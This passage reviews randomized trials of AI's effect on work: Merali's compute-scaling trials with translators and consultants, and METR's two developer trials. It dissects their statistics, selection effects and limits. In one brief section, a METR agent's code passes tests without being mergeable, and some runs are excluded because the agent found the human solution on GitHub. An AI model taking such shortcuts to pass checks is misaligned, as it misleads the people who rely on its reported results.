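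The Institute recruited volunteers through social media and email, inviting them to "develop your coding and AI skills". This self-selection does not bias the comparison between the arms, because participants were randomly assigned after they signed up. However, the results apply best to researchers who are interested in replication and curious about AI, and less well to a journal's paid staff, for example.

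Motivation could have biased the comparison. Everyone received co-authorship however well their team did, and teams could leave early, so they had little reward for spending another hour looking for errors. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that human-only teams may have felt they had something to prove, while people with ChatGPT may have left some of the responsibility to it. That could explain part of the gap in major errors, but employees with an AI tool may well behave the same way.

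The organisers also had to trust the AI-led teams not to look at the files. Cheating would have raised those teams' scores, so it cannot explain why they were so low.

The analysis has two smaller problems. First, AI-assisted teams averaged 8.0 years of coding experience, compared with 9.4 for human-only teams. Chance could have produced that difference, but the analysis adjusts for academic rank and not coding experience, so the AI-assisted teams may have found a few fewer errors because of it. Second, the 103 teams include those from the Toronto pilot, which took place before the researchers registered their plan on May 2, 2024, so they had seen part of their data before they committed to an analysis.

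## Model size and professional productivity: Ali Merali's trials

The teams in the replication games used whichever ChatGPT model was current on the day, so their results could not show how much a better model would have helped. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, designed trials to measure that. In July 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $54,650 under its 2023 call for a series of RCTs on how a model's scale affects the people who use it for economically relevant tasks. Scale here means training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

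Merali randomly assigned each professional one of 13 LLMs or no model. The models differed widely in compute, so Merali could fit a line through the results and estimate how much more a model with ten times the compute would help. A trial of only one model gives little indication of how much the next model would help.

Models have to be assigned at random because records of ordinary use would mislead. For example, people may save their hardest tasks for the strongest model, making it look worse, according to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), a study of software developers. Other researchers had already used random assignment with image generators. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), 2,059 people tried to copy a target picture using one of three versions of DALL-E, and they didn't know which version they had.

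### The translators

Merali registered the first trial, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2024), in July 2024 with a plan for 336 translators. The final sample was 300 translators, recruited through the freelance sites Freelancer and Fiverr and split evenly between Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. All had at least a year of professional experience. Each translated one text from English without AI, to measure skill, and then five more with an assigned model or without AI. The texts included academic abstracts, a parliamentary question about the harvest and a passage of fiction, and took about ten minutes each.

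Translators earned $10 for satisfactory work on all six texts, plus $2 for each text that scored at least 6 out of 7. Each score was the average of three experienced translators' ratings. The main measure of productivity was earnings per minute, including bonuses, so it reflected both speed and quality.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports that translators without AI took 601 seconds per text and those with AI took 414, or 31% less. For each tenfold increase in compute, translators were 12.3% faster, scored 0.25 points higher and earned 16.1% more per minute. Merali gives a p-value of 0.001 for the earnings result, but the published coefficient and standard error imply about 0.01.

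### Reading the line

The 12.3% comes from a regression, a method that finds the line that best fits the data. In its simplest version, the line is:

seconds per text = 1,686.8 − 51.35 × log₁₀(compute)

The logarithm goes up by one whenever compute goes up tenfold. For a model trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the line predicts 1,686.8 − 51.35 × 24, or about 454 seconds per text. For a model with ten times the compute, it predicts 403 seconds. The saving of 51 seconds (95% confidence interval about 20 to 82 seconds) is 12.3% of the 414-second average.

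The interval is probably too narrow, because the standard errors appear to be calculated as if all 1,392 AI-assisted translations were independent. Each translator did five, and a fast translator is likely to be fast on all of them. If translators kept the same model throughout, as the trial's description suggests, the data contain less information than 1,392 independent translations would.

A straight line also cannot hold forever, because translation time would reach zero after eight more tenfold increases. Merali's revised paper also includes a version that avoids this problem, in which each tenfold increase cuts time by a constant percentage. That version gives a saving of about 9% per tenfold increase, so the size of the headline effect depends partly on the shape of the curve.

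Having any model mattered more than having a larger one. The gap between no model and an average model was 187 seconds, as much as the line predicts for a more than thousandfold increase in compute.

Merali also split the translators by how long they took on the first, unassisted text. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the slower half's time by 21.1% and the faster half's by 4.9% (p = 0.017 for the difference). Merali calls the slower half low-skilled, but some of them may just have been careful, and people who take longer have more time to save.

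### Consultants, data analysts and managers

A second paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), repeated the design with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Most came from Prolific, an online research platform. Each had at least a year of experience and a salary above $40,000, and the screening rejected about 90% of applicants. Each participant did one task from their own profession, such as choosing a steel supplier or writing a memo on a public relations crisis, which took about 26 minutes on average. They earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if expert graders rated it at least 5 out of 7.

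| Effect of ten times more training compute | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | −12.3% (p = 0.001) | −6% (p ≈ 0.31) |
| Grade out of 7 | +0.25 (p < 0.001) | −0.03, analysis and writing tasks only (p ≈ 0.85) |
| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | +$0.19 (p ≈ 0.01) | +$0.22 (p ≈ 0.30) |

The second trial found a clear benefit from AI but no clear benefit from a larger model. Merali reports that access to any AI model raised base earnings per minute by 81%, from $0.69 to $1.24, and earnings with bonuses by 146%. Both percentages are probably too high. The $0.69 is the constant in a regression that adjusts for profession and task, so it estimates earnings on one reference task, not the control arm's average. Without the adjustment, the control arm earned $0.98 per minute and AI users earned 50% more, or 71% more with bonuses.

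Even 50% is hard to reconcile with the time saved. AI users finished 143 seconds sooner on average, about 9% of the control arm's 1,600 seconds, and that difference was not significant. This is probably because an average of earnings per minute gives great weight to a few very quick people. Someone who finishes in five minutes earns $3 a minute, while someone who takes an hour earns $0.25 a minute. The gain in quality is easier to interpret. AI users scored 0.6 points higher on the seven-point scale (p < 0.001).

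The plan for this trial also changed. Merali's May 2025 registration covered 16 models and five professions, including solicitors and software engineers, but the paper covers 13 models and three professions. The paper cites the registration number of the translators' trial instead of the 2025 one. The main analysis in the public part of the 2025 registration is productivity against compute, and the second trial's result on that test was null.

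### Separating compute from other progress

Merali's main finding from the second trial is that each year of progress in models cut task time by 8% (p ≈ 0.04). Merali estimated this with a regression on each model's release date, counted in months from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Newer models improve because developers use more compute and because they find better designs, data and training methods, which Merali calls algorithmic progress.

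Merali separated the effect of compute from that of algorithmic progress by subtracting one estimate from another. In the release-date regression, the logarithm of time falls by 0.0069 a month, or 0.083 a year. In the compute regression, it falls by 0.0608 for each tenfold increase in compute. Compute grew about sixfold a year, which is 0.79 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so it accounts for 0.79 × 0.0608, or 0.048, of the yearly fall. Merali attributes the remaining 0.035 to algorithmic progress. Compute's share is therefore 58%, as in the paper's discussion, although the abstract gives 56%.

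The data cannot support a split this precise. The confidence interval for the effect of each tenfold increase in compute runs from 16% faster work to 6% slower work, so compute could account for all of the gain or none of it.

The two regressions also cover different people. In the release-date regression, Merali counted people without AI as if they had used a model from month zero, so the 8% mixes the gain from having any model with the gain from having a newer one. The compute regression includes only AI users. Subtracting one estimate from the other therefore does not isolate algorithmic progress. Larger models also tend to be newer, so the compute regression probably attributes to compute some improvements that came from better methods. A regression on both compute and release date would address this more directly, though 13 models may be too few to separate the two effects well.

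### Tasks that need tools

Merali called four of the nine tasks "agentic", meaning that they took several steps with outside tools or documents, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet or finding figures in long reports by the International Monetary Fund. The other five needed only analysis and writing. AI raised earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 per minute on those five tasks (p < 0.001) and by $0.34 on the agentic ones (p = 0.46). The difference between the two gains is narrowly significant (p = 0.043).

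The gap arose partly because participants used a text chat with limited tool access, so the model could describe a chart but the person had to build it. Merali acknowledges that this set-up may underestimate what AI can do on such tasks. The result applies to chat assistants, and agents that open files and run programs could do much better.

Merali reports that a year of model progress cut the time taken by 10.7% on analysis and writing tasks and by 4.8% on agentic tasks. Adjusted for participants' background, the figures are about 10.5% and 9.6%, so there is less evidence that newer models help more with one kind of task than the other.

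### Better models, same grades

Merali also had the graders score answers that the models wrote alone on the analysis and writing tasks. Those grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged above 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it. The grades of people using AI did not rise with the size of the model, so those using the strongest models handed in worse work than the models produced alone.

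Merali concludes that people can improve a draft that is only slightly better than their own work, but pull a much better one down towards their own level. This is plausible, and Zhang and colleagues saw a similar shortfall when beginners answered biology questions with LLMs. But Merali's participants also had a reason to stop early, because a grade of 5 earned the same bonus as a 7, and some may have given the model only part of the task. The trial's results do not distinguish between these explanations.

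The flat result is also imprecise. The slope's confidence interval runs from −0.33 to +0.27 points per tenfold increase, which excludes the 0.51 that the models achieved alone but just includes the 0.25 that Merali found among translators.

### How far the results stretch

The second paper extrapolates to the whole United States economy and predicts a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years. Merali uses a formula from the economist Daron Acemoglu that multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) by labour's share of costs (57%) and by the gain on each task. Merali estimates that last figure at 175% by compounding the 81% gain above with five years of 8% annual time savings. The product is 0.199 × 0.57 × 1.75, or about 20%.

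This is too optimistic even if the trial's estimates are right. Merali describes the third number as a saving in labour costs or a boost to productivity, but those are different quantities. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 64% less time for the same work, and no saving can exceed 100%. Using 64% in the formula lowers the gain to about 7%. Merali also assumes that AI is worth using on every exposed task.

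The trials covered only short tasks with clear instructions, but much professional work takes days and depends on knowledge of a particular client or project. Results can differ sharply in that setting. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI on real tasks. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* measured changes that developers completed and merged into shared code, and found that they did not complete more with higher-scoring models.

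The range of models is also narrow. The translators' models spanned slightly more than a hundredfold range in compute, and that trial took place shortly before September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, the best score on its index of model capabilities has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. A line fitted to the older models may understate what newer ones can do, or the newer models' gains may not carry over to the people using them, as the grades in the second trial suggest.

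Participants also had little time to learn their assigned model. They rated themselves as fairly familiar with AI tools and did a short practice task, but nobody used the same model for weeks. Practice may matter more than model size. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a laboratory study by Li and colleagues in which better user skills improved performance more than upgrading from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did.

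### What $54,650 paid for

The translators' result is the clearest positive finding among the trials described so far. RAND detected no effect on attack plans, and AI-assisted teams in the replication games found fewer major errors. Translation suits LLMs well, and the translators could check drafts quickly because they knew both languages.

The trials were also cheap. The 300 translators could earn at most $22 each and the roughly 500 professionals at most $30, so total payments to participants could not have exceeded about $22,000, excluding fees and graders' pay. Merali thanks Open Philanthropy in the first paper and Coefficient Giving, its new name, in the second. The original grant was for a series of trials and could have covered much of the cost of both.

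A month after Merali's grant, the funder gave 19 times as much ($1,052,500) for tests, without human participants, of how well LLM agents speed up AI research, according to Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)*.

A larger grant could have answered the question the second trial left open. If the true effect of compute is 6%, as Merali estimated, a trial would need about 2,400 AI-assisted tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The compute regression used 316. At $30 a task, participants' pay for the larger trial would total at most $72,000.

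## METR's 2025 trial with experienced software developers

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial on people's real work, whereas Merali's participants had spent minutes on tasks written by a researcher. Joel Becker, Nate Rush, Beth Barnes and David Rein recruited 16 experienced programmers and timed them on jobs from their own to-do lists, in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each job, whether the programmer could use AI. Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save them time, and after the trial they still believed it had.

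### Why METR timed real work

The trial grew out of a worry that AI models might greatly speed up AI research and development, and Becker and colleagues told participants that they wanted to know when this might happen. Faster research would lead to better models, which could speed up the research again. Much of that research consists of writing, testing and fixing code, so studying programmers is a good way to look for the start of this loop.

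METR gave participants several reasons why test scores did not show whether it had started. Benchmark tasks are often artificial and lack the detail of real projects. A model working alone needs supporting software (scaffolding), and a trivial fault in it can make a capable model look useless. Benchmarks also stop being useful quickly, because models soon go from making some progress to scoring almost perfectly. Timing a person who works with the model avoids many of these problems, because the person can help the model when it gets stuck, and even a weak model may save a little time.

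Becker and colleagues list six earlier studies that found AI helped programmers, with gains between 21% and 65%. Some used invented tasks, and others measured output, such as lines of code or the number of changes a programmer submitted. AI can raise those counts without anyone getting more done, because programmers may write longer code or split one change into three. METR therefore fixed the list of tasks before randomly assigning them and measured how long each one took.

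The slowdown in METR's projects is only indirect evidence about AI research, though, because the projects match that work loosely. METR preferred projects relevant to AI, but the four machine-learning libraries among the named projects supplied only 40 of the 246 tasks. The other named projects included a compiler and a simulated web browser. Newman (2025) points out in *Not So Fast* that AI tools are better suited to some work inside AI companies, such as coding a small training experiment, than to large, old software.

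### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

All the projects were open source, so anyone can read the code and propose changes. METR found regular contributors through its own contacts, online forums and GitHub, which hosts many such projects. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had each made about 1,500 changes to theirs. METR discarded the work of three other people, two because their projects had paused and one because of widespread cheating.

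Each task went through the same steps:

1. The developer described the task and forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. METR asked for tasks of two hours or less where possible.
2. METR flipped a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI.
3. The developer did the work, usually while recording their screen.
4. The developer submitted the change to the project, where another contributor typically reviewed it, and made any corrections.
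5. The developer reported the minutes of active work before and after the review.

METR randomly allowed AI on 136 tasks and forbade it on 110. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. On the other tasks, they had to avoid generative AI but could still use search engines. METR assigned 25 early tasks by a random method other than the coin flip it used for the rest, and leaving them out changes the estimated slowdown only from 19% to 20%.

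METR gave the developers subscriptions to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and an agent that can search and edit files and run commands. It held a half-hour call with each developer to set up the study and teach the basics of the agent. The developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, two models from the AI company Anthropic.

METR paid developers $150 an hour. At an average of two hours per task, their working time cost about $74,000, close to what participants' pay would have cost in the larger trial that Merali would have needed. METR decided against a bonus for each finished task because developers might have split tasks up or lowered their standards to collect it. Hourly pay gave developers no reason to hurry, although METR expected this to have little effect on how they worked.

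### Why METR randomized tasks and not people

METR randomly assigned each task, rather than each developer, to the AI or control arm, and all 16 developers ended up with tasks in both. The comparison is therefore mostly between the same people's work with and without AI. Sixteen people are too few for an ordinary trial, which assigns each person to one arm. With eight developers in each arm, a difference in results could easily have come from one arm having faster developers or projects that demanded less careful work.

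It also yields many more data points. Judging from the published confidence interval, task times typically differed from the statistical model's predictions by a factor of about 1.85 in either direction. With that much noise and only one task from each of 16 people, 95% of estimates would fall between about half the true ratio and nearly double it, whereas with 246 tasks they would fall within about 17% of it.

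METR could also have asked each developer for 15 tasks and put them all in the same arm. That would have averaged out chance differences between tasks but not lasting differences between developers. METR (2026) gives lower statistical power as one drawback of randomizing by developer. The loss of power might have been modest in this trial, because Becker and colleagues found that developers differed little once the analysis accounted for the developers' forecasts, but they could not have counted on that beforehand.

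One weakness of the design is that developers chose the order of their tasks after the coin flips, so they could have saved the tasks without AI for the hours when they had the most energy. No developer reported doing this, but METR could not rule it out. Another weakness is that the design requires people willing to give up AI on about half their tasks.

### How METR calculated the 19%

METR's measure is the percentage change in completion time:

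change = (average time with AI available ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A value of −50% means that tasks took half as long with AI, and +100% means that they took twice as long.

The simplest calculation, comparing the two average completion times directly, gives a slowdown of 34%. But by chance, the tasks in the AI arm were slightly harder. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, 9% more than the 106 minutes forecast for the control tasks. Dividing 1.34 by 1.09 gives 1.23, or a slowdown of about 23%.

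Becker and colleagues made this adjustment more carefully with a regression:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which serves as a measure of difficulty. The regression estimates α, β and δ from the data, and ε is the variation it leaves unexplained. The number of interest, β, is the effect of AI on the logarithm of time, so e^β is the ratio of completion time with AI to completion time without it, and e^β − 1 is the fractional change.

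The published estimate of 19% implies that β is about 0.174. If a developer forecasts the same time for two tasks and the line predicts 120 minutes for the one without AI, it predicts 120 × e^0.174 = 120 × 1.19, or about 143 minutes, for the one with AI. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the flip could not influence the forecasts, and adjusting for them does not bias the estimate.

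According to METR, the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. A task that takes two hours without AI would take between 122 and 167 minutes with it. The interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, but the data are also consistent with almost no slowdown.

The main calculation treats tasks as separate pieces of evidence, although each developer supplied several. Becker and colleagues checked this by grouping the tasks by developer, which gave similar intervals. Repeatedly drawing random samples of developers, and of tasks within each developer, from the data gave a somewhat wider interval. The published interval excludes zero by only two percentage points, so the conclusion that AI slowed these developers down is less secure than the conclusion that it did not save them 20% or more.

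Other analysis choices changed the result less. About 12% of tasks had not gone through review by the end of the study, and METR filled in the average review time for those. Adding an hour to the missing reviews in only one arm moved the estimated slowdown to 14% or 23%, depending on the arm. On tasks with recordings, the estimated slowdown was 25% when measured by video length and 24% when measured by the developers' own reports.

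### What people expected and what happened

| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The experts had read a description of the trial, including the projects and the developers' experience with AI tools. METR offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate forecast and about a third up to $100. They still expected AI to cut the developers' working time by more than a third.

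The developers' own error is more striking because they had done the work. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they believed afterwards that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, but it had raised it to 119. They gave this estimate once, for all their tasks together, in exit interviews held between a day and about six weeks after their last task. Poor memory may have contributed to the error, but the estimate was close to their forecast before starting.

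The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They also had some sense of which tasks suited AI. On the third of tasks where they expected the biggest savings, 33% or more, AI did not slow them down, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. They seem to have ranked the tasks correctly but misjudged how suitable a task had to be before AI saved time.

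METR's staff and hired reviewers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds, to see how developers spent their time. After they removed broken or unreliable recordings, 74 recordings were left. With AI available, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on the screen. METR labelled shorter recordings first, and Newman reports that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from this breakdown.

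### Screening 21 possible causes

The result surprised METR, so Becker and colleagues listed 21 possible causes, including flaws in the experiment and features of the people, the projects or the tools. They tested each using surveys, interviews, recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found that five were likely causes, ten were unclear, and the evidence counted against six.

| Likely cause | Main evidence |
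|---|---|
| Too much faith in AI | Developers were free to stop using AI but expected it to save time |
| Familiarity with the project | The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers said they knew well |
| Large, complex code | Developers reported that AI edited unrelated parts of the project |
| Unreliable output | Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions |
| Unwritten knowledge | Developers said that AI lacked context that only long-time contributors had |

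Developers who want to finish quickly will stop using AI if they notice it slowing them down, so access to it should never slow them down much. A slowdown requires people who misjudge the tool or who value something besides speed. The other four causes explain why AI was a poor fit for this work, but developers kept using it because they overestimated how much it helped.

Unreliable output took up developers' time even when they kept it. Three quarters said they read every line of the AI's code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. On the recorded tasks, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's output. One developer lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before starting again without it.

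The six unlikely causes were mostly possible flaws in the experiment. Developers who used similar editors in both arms were 24% slower with AI, so an unfamiliar editor probably did not cause the slowdown. Reviewers found AI use in only three of 54 labelled recordings where it was forbidden, and in about 84% of those where it was allowed. Developers left 13 assigned tasks unfinished, seven without AI and six with it, and those who finished everything were still 21% slower with AI. Other ways of measuring time and other statistical models gave similar results, and most developers had used leading AI models of the time.

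One of the ten unclear causes was that developers may have done more thorough work with AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and longer code is not necessarily better. Developers who thought AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others, when they should have been slowed down more if this explanation were right. The researchers also told Newman privately that automatically generated files make line counts very noisy, and that when they read the code, they found at most slightly more tests and comments.

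Working with AI may also be easier even when it is slower. Some developers said it took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. If they were accepting slower work in exchange for less effort, the 19% slowdown is real but doesn't reflect the tool's full value to them.

Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single piece of this evidence. Each comparison splits 246 tasks into smaller groups, and the results vary widely. For example, the slowdown is 42% among developers who finished all their no-AI tasks and 21% among those who finished all their AI tasks. The screening gives better evidence that no simple flaw explains the result than it does of how much each likely cause contributed.

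### Passing the tests without finishing the job

METR then examined why models that did well on coding benchmarks had been so little help. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which worked without human help. The tasks had taken the human developers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent did not see the automated tests those developers had written to check their own solutions.

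The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time (95% confidence interval about 19 points either way). The researchers then read 15 of its solutions, one per task, and judged that the project could not have merged any of them into its shared code without substantial extra work. All four that had passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had missing or poor documentation. The researchers excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

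The researchers estimated that the four passing solutions would still need 26 minutes of human work each, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on an average task. A developer who gets working code from a model still has to understand it, test it and bring it up to the project's standards. If the developer could have written the code from memory, this can take longer than writing it.

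This evidence is suggestive but thin. The sample was tiny, the reviewers were METR researchers rather than the projects' own maintainers, the agent had only basic tools, and both projects had unusually strict rules. But the result explains how a model could pass automatic tests fairly often and still slow people down.

### Objections and replies

Sixteen developers cannot represent the profession, and one of them supplied 28 tasks while another supplied only two. Twelve of the 16 were slower with AI, so the average slowdown does not come from one or two people, but a different 16 might have given a different number. Becker and colleagues say that they do not claim to represent most software work, and that they have no evidence that AI fails to speed up most developers.

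Recruitment could also have introduced a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people in a study differ systematically from those left out. People who rely heavily on AI may have chosen not to join because they did not want to give it up on half their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that he was unlikely to join another such study for that reason.

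The hardest objection to answer is that the trial studied mature projects, and METR does not dispute it. These developers knew their code so well that AI could add little to their knowledge, and the code was so large that the model often misinterpreted it. AI can add more when a programmer is working on an unfamiliar project, and it has less code to interpret when the project is small and new. Becker and colleagues write that their results are consistent with large speed-ups in such settings.

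The most common complaint concerned practice. All but 7% of the developers had used tools such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor. The programmer Simon Willison argued on his blog that AI coding tools take much longer to learn than people expect, and that the trial had mainly recorded developers on the way up the learning curve. Nate Rush answered for Becker and colleagues with several points:

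- Earlier studies had found speed-ups among developers with similar or less practice, so inexperience cannot by itself explain why this trial came out differently.
- Before the result, outside reviewers who worried about experience had asked only about prompting, which nearly all the developers had done. People considered Cursor easy to learn for users of VSCode, the popular editor from which its makers built it.
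- The expert forecasters knew how much practice the developers had, and were still far too optimistic.
- Developers with a great deal of AI experience might have become worse at working without it. The measured benefit of AI would then rise although the AI itself helped no more than before.
- Some skills may appear only after hundreds of hours, and the trial could not test for those.

The comparison with earlier studies is not decisive, because a beginner may get by with a new tool on a simple exercise and still struggle with it in a million lines of old code. The trial's own data are better evidence against Willison's view. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI did not shrink the slowdown, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor. Willison agreed with Rush's distrust of single explanations, but the developers' deep knowledge of their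 projects stood out to him as an explanation.

One developer's results seemed to support the learning-curve theory. He was the only participant who had reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, and he worked roughly 25% faster with AI. After Becker and colleagues put the paper online, a second developer told them that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed him down. Counting both men moves the estimate for experienced users from about 25% faster to roughly no change. Two people are too few to settle whether long practice helps, but the correction greatly weakens the most quoted evidence that it does.

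Another doubt is that everyone knew which tasks allowed AI, since a coding assistant can't be hidden from its user. Newman considered whether developers worked extra hard without AI to beat it. That effect should fade as the novelty wears off, but he reports that it did not. He also considered whether people overused AI because they were in a study about it. Developers who said they used AI as normal were slowed down less than those who experimented or used it as much as possible, but they were still no faster than without it. Newman found the result convincing, though he is not a detached judge, as he had early access to the study and Becker and colleagues thank him for his close review.

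### How the Copilot experiment differed

The best-known earlier trial found almost the opposite. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes this 2022 GitHub experiment, which Open Philanthropy later cited as a model. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers to write the same small web server and randomly gave 45 of them Copilot. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it.

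| | Copilot experiment | METR trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 95 freelancers | 16 regular contributors to mature projects |
| Chance assigned AI to | Each person | Each task |
| Work | One web server, the same for everyone | 246 tasks from developers' own lists |
| Standard for finishing | Passing 12 automatic tests | The developer's and the project's own standards |
| Measure of time | GitHub's automatic records | Developers' reports, checked against recordings |
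| Pay | $20 to $160, more for finishing sooner | $150 an hour |
| Change in completion time | −56% (−89% to −21%) | +19% (+2% to +39%) |

When every participant does the same task, researchers don't need forecasts to adjust for difficulty, and a computer can check when the work is done. But a person can write the same server for the first time only once, so Peng and colleagues had to randomize people rather than tasks. That was enough to detect an effect as large as 56%, although the confidence interval is wide.

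The fixed task also limits how far the result applies to programming in general. Becker and colleagues object that a basic web server is unlike most software work and probably resembles many examples in the model's training data. The participants could see the 12 tests, and nobody judged whether the code was good enough for a project that others would maintain. In METR's trial, much of the AI's output fell short of that standard.

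Another weakness of the Copilot experiment is that its comparison of times includes only the people who completed the task, 35 in each arm, and leaves out the other 25 participants. Random assignment made the original groups comparable, but the two groups of finishers may not have been. The share who finished was higher with Copilot, though not by a statistically significant margin, so the omission probably did not create the whole effect.

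Peng and colleagues found some sign that less experienced programmers gained more from Copilot (p = 0.06), which fits METR's finding that AI helped least where developers knew the work best. The two trials also differ in many other ways, including the tool and the pay, so neither disproves the other.

Participants misjudged AI's effect in both trials, but in opposite directions. Copilot users and the control group, which had seen a short demonstration, both guessed a gain of about 35%, below the measured 56%. METR's developers guessed that AI had saved them time, but it had slowed them down. People's impressions of AI are therefore unreliable, and because they can be too low as well as too high, researchers cannot correct them by subtracting a fixed amount.

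### A result about early 2025

Developers did most of METR's tasks in February and March 2025, before the release of newer models such as Claude 4 Opus. They worked mainly on one task at a time, asking the AI for changes and checking them. The agents that people later ran for long stretches, or several at once, were new or did not yet exist. Becker and colleagues wrote that better models, or better ways of using the existing ones, could speed up the same developers on the same projects. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up, although its second trial could not reliably measure by how much.

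## METR's second developer trial and why it gave no reliable answer

In August 2025, METR began a second trial to see whether newer tools had changed the result of the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports that the results were unreliable because a growing share of developers did not want to work without AI, and some who took part withheld tasks they expected AI to help with most.

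### A larger trial at a third of the pay

As in the first trial, METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The second trial had 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks, compared with 16 developers and 246 tasks in the first. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including some that were small, new or less mature, which partly answered the objection that METR had studied only large, old codebases.

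During 2025, more open-source developers also took up agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

### The estimates and the minus sign

| | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval | A two-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 143 minutes |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 98 minutes |
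| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 115 minutes |

METR wrote of "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI, though a reader could easily take it for a slowdown. Some posts got the direction right but announced that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to these posts because METR had said that the data were too compromised to rely on. The posts also got the arithmetic wrong, since someone who needs 18% less time per task completes about 22% more tasks in an hour (1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22).

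Both intervals for the second trial include zero, so neither estimate shows that AI saved time. The evidence of a change since the first trial is a little stronger. If the two trials were independent, chance alone would produce a swing as large as the one from +19% to −18% only about two times in 100. But the −18% comes from the ten developers who were willing to return, and they may not represent the original 16.

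### The people and tasks that went missing

More developers than before told METR that they would not want to do half their work without AI. One participant in the first trial, asked to return, was torn between helping with the research and "I really like using AI!" Random assignment cannot correct for this selection effect because it only makes the two arms comparable among people who sign up. METR thinks the main cause was developers' rising expectations of AI, with the pay cut contributing. Expectations and pay both changed between the trials, so the data cannot show how much each contributed.

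Developers who did take part also chose which tasks to submit. In surveys, 30% to 50% of them said they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

An invented example shows how much withholding tasks can change the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves ten minutes on each of seven tasks and cuts the other three to ten minutes each. All ten tasks take 1,000 minutes without AI and 7 × 90 + 3 × 10 = 660 minutes with it, so the true change in completion time is −34%. The developer doesn't submit the last three because they might have to do them by hand. METR randomizes only the other seven and measures a change of −10%.

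The −10% figure is correct for the seven tasks but badly wrong for the developer's work as a whole. Recruiting hundreds more developers who behaved the same way would only narrow the confidence interval around that figure.

Developers expected AI to help more on the missing tasks, so METR infers that those tasks would have shown larger gains. The first trial showed that developers' expectations can be unreliable, but the second trial's public data support METR's inference. An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

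TFD also made a rough adjustment for selection. It assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the data, where the best developer was 25% faster. This gave a 20% speedup, which TFD offered as an illustration, not a best guess. Half is probably too high, because METR thinks selection affected a minority of developers and tasks. But the adjustment cannot account for gains larger than any in the sample, such as a 20-hour job that takes two hours with AI.

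### Unfinished tasks and overlapping agents

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Abandoning tasks after the coin flip that decides whether AI is allowed biases the comparison, while withholding tasks before the flip still leaves a fair comparison of the remaining ones.

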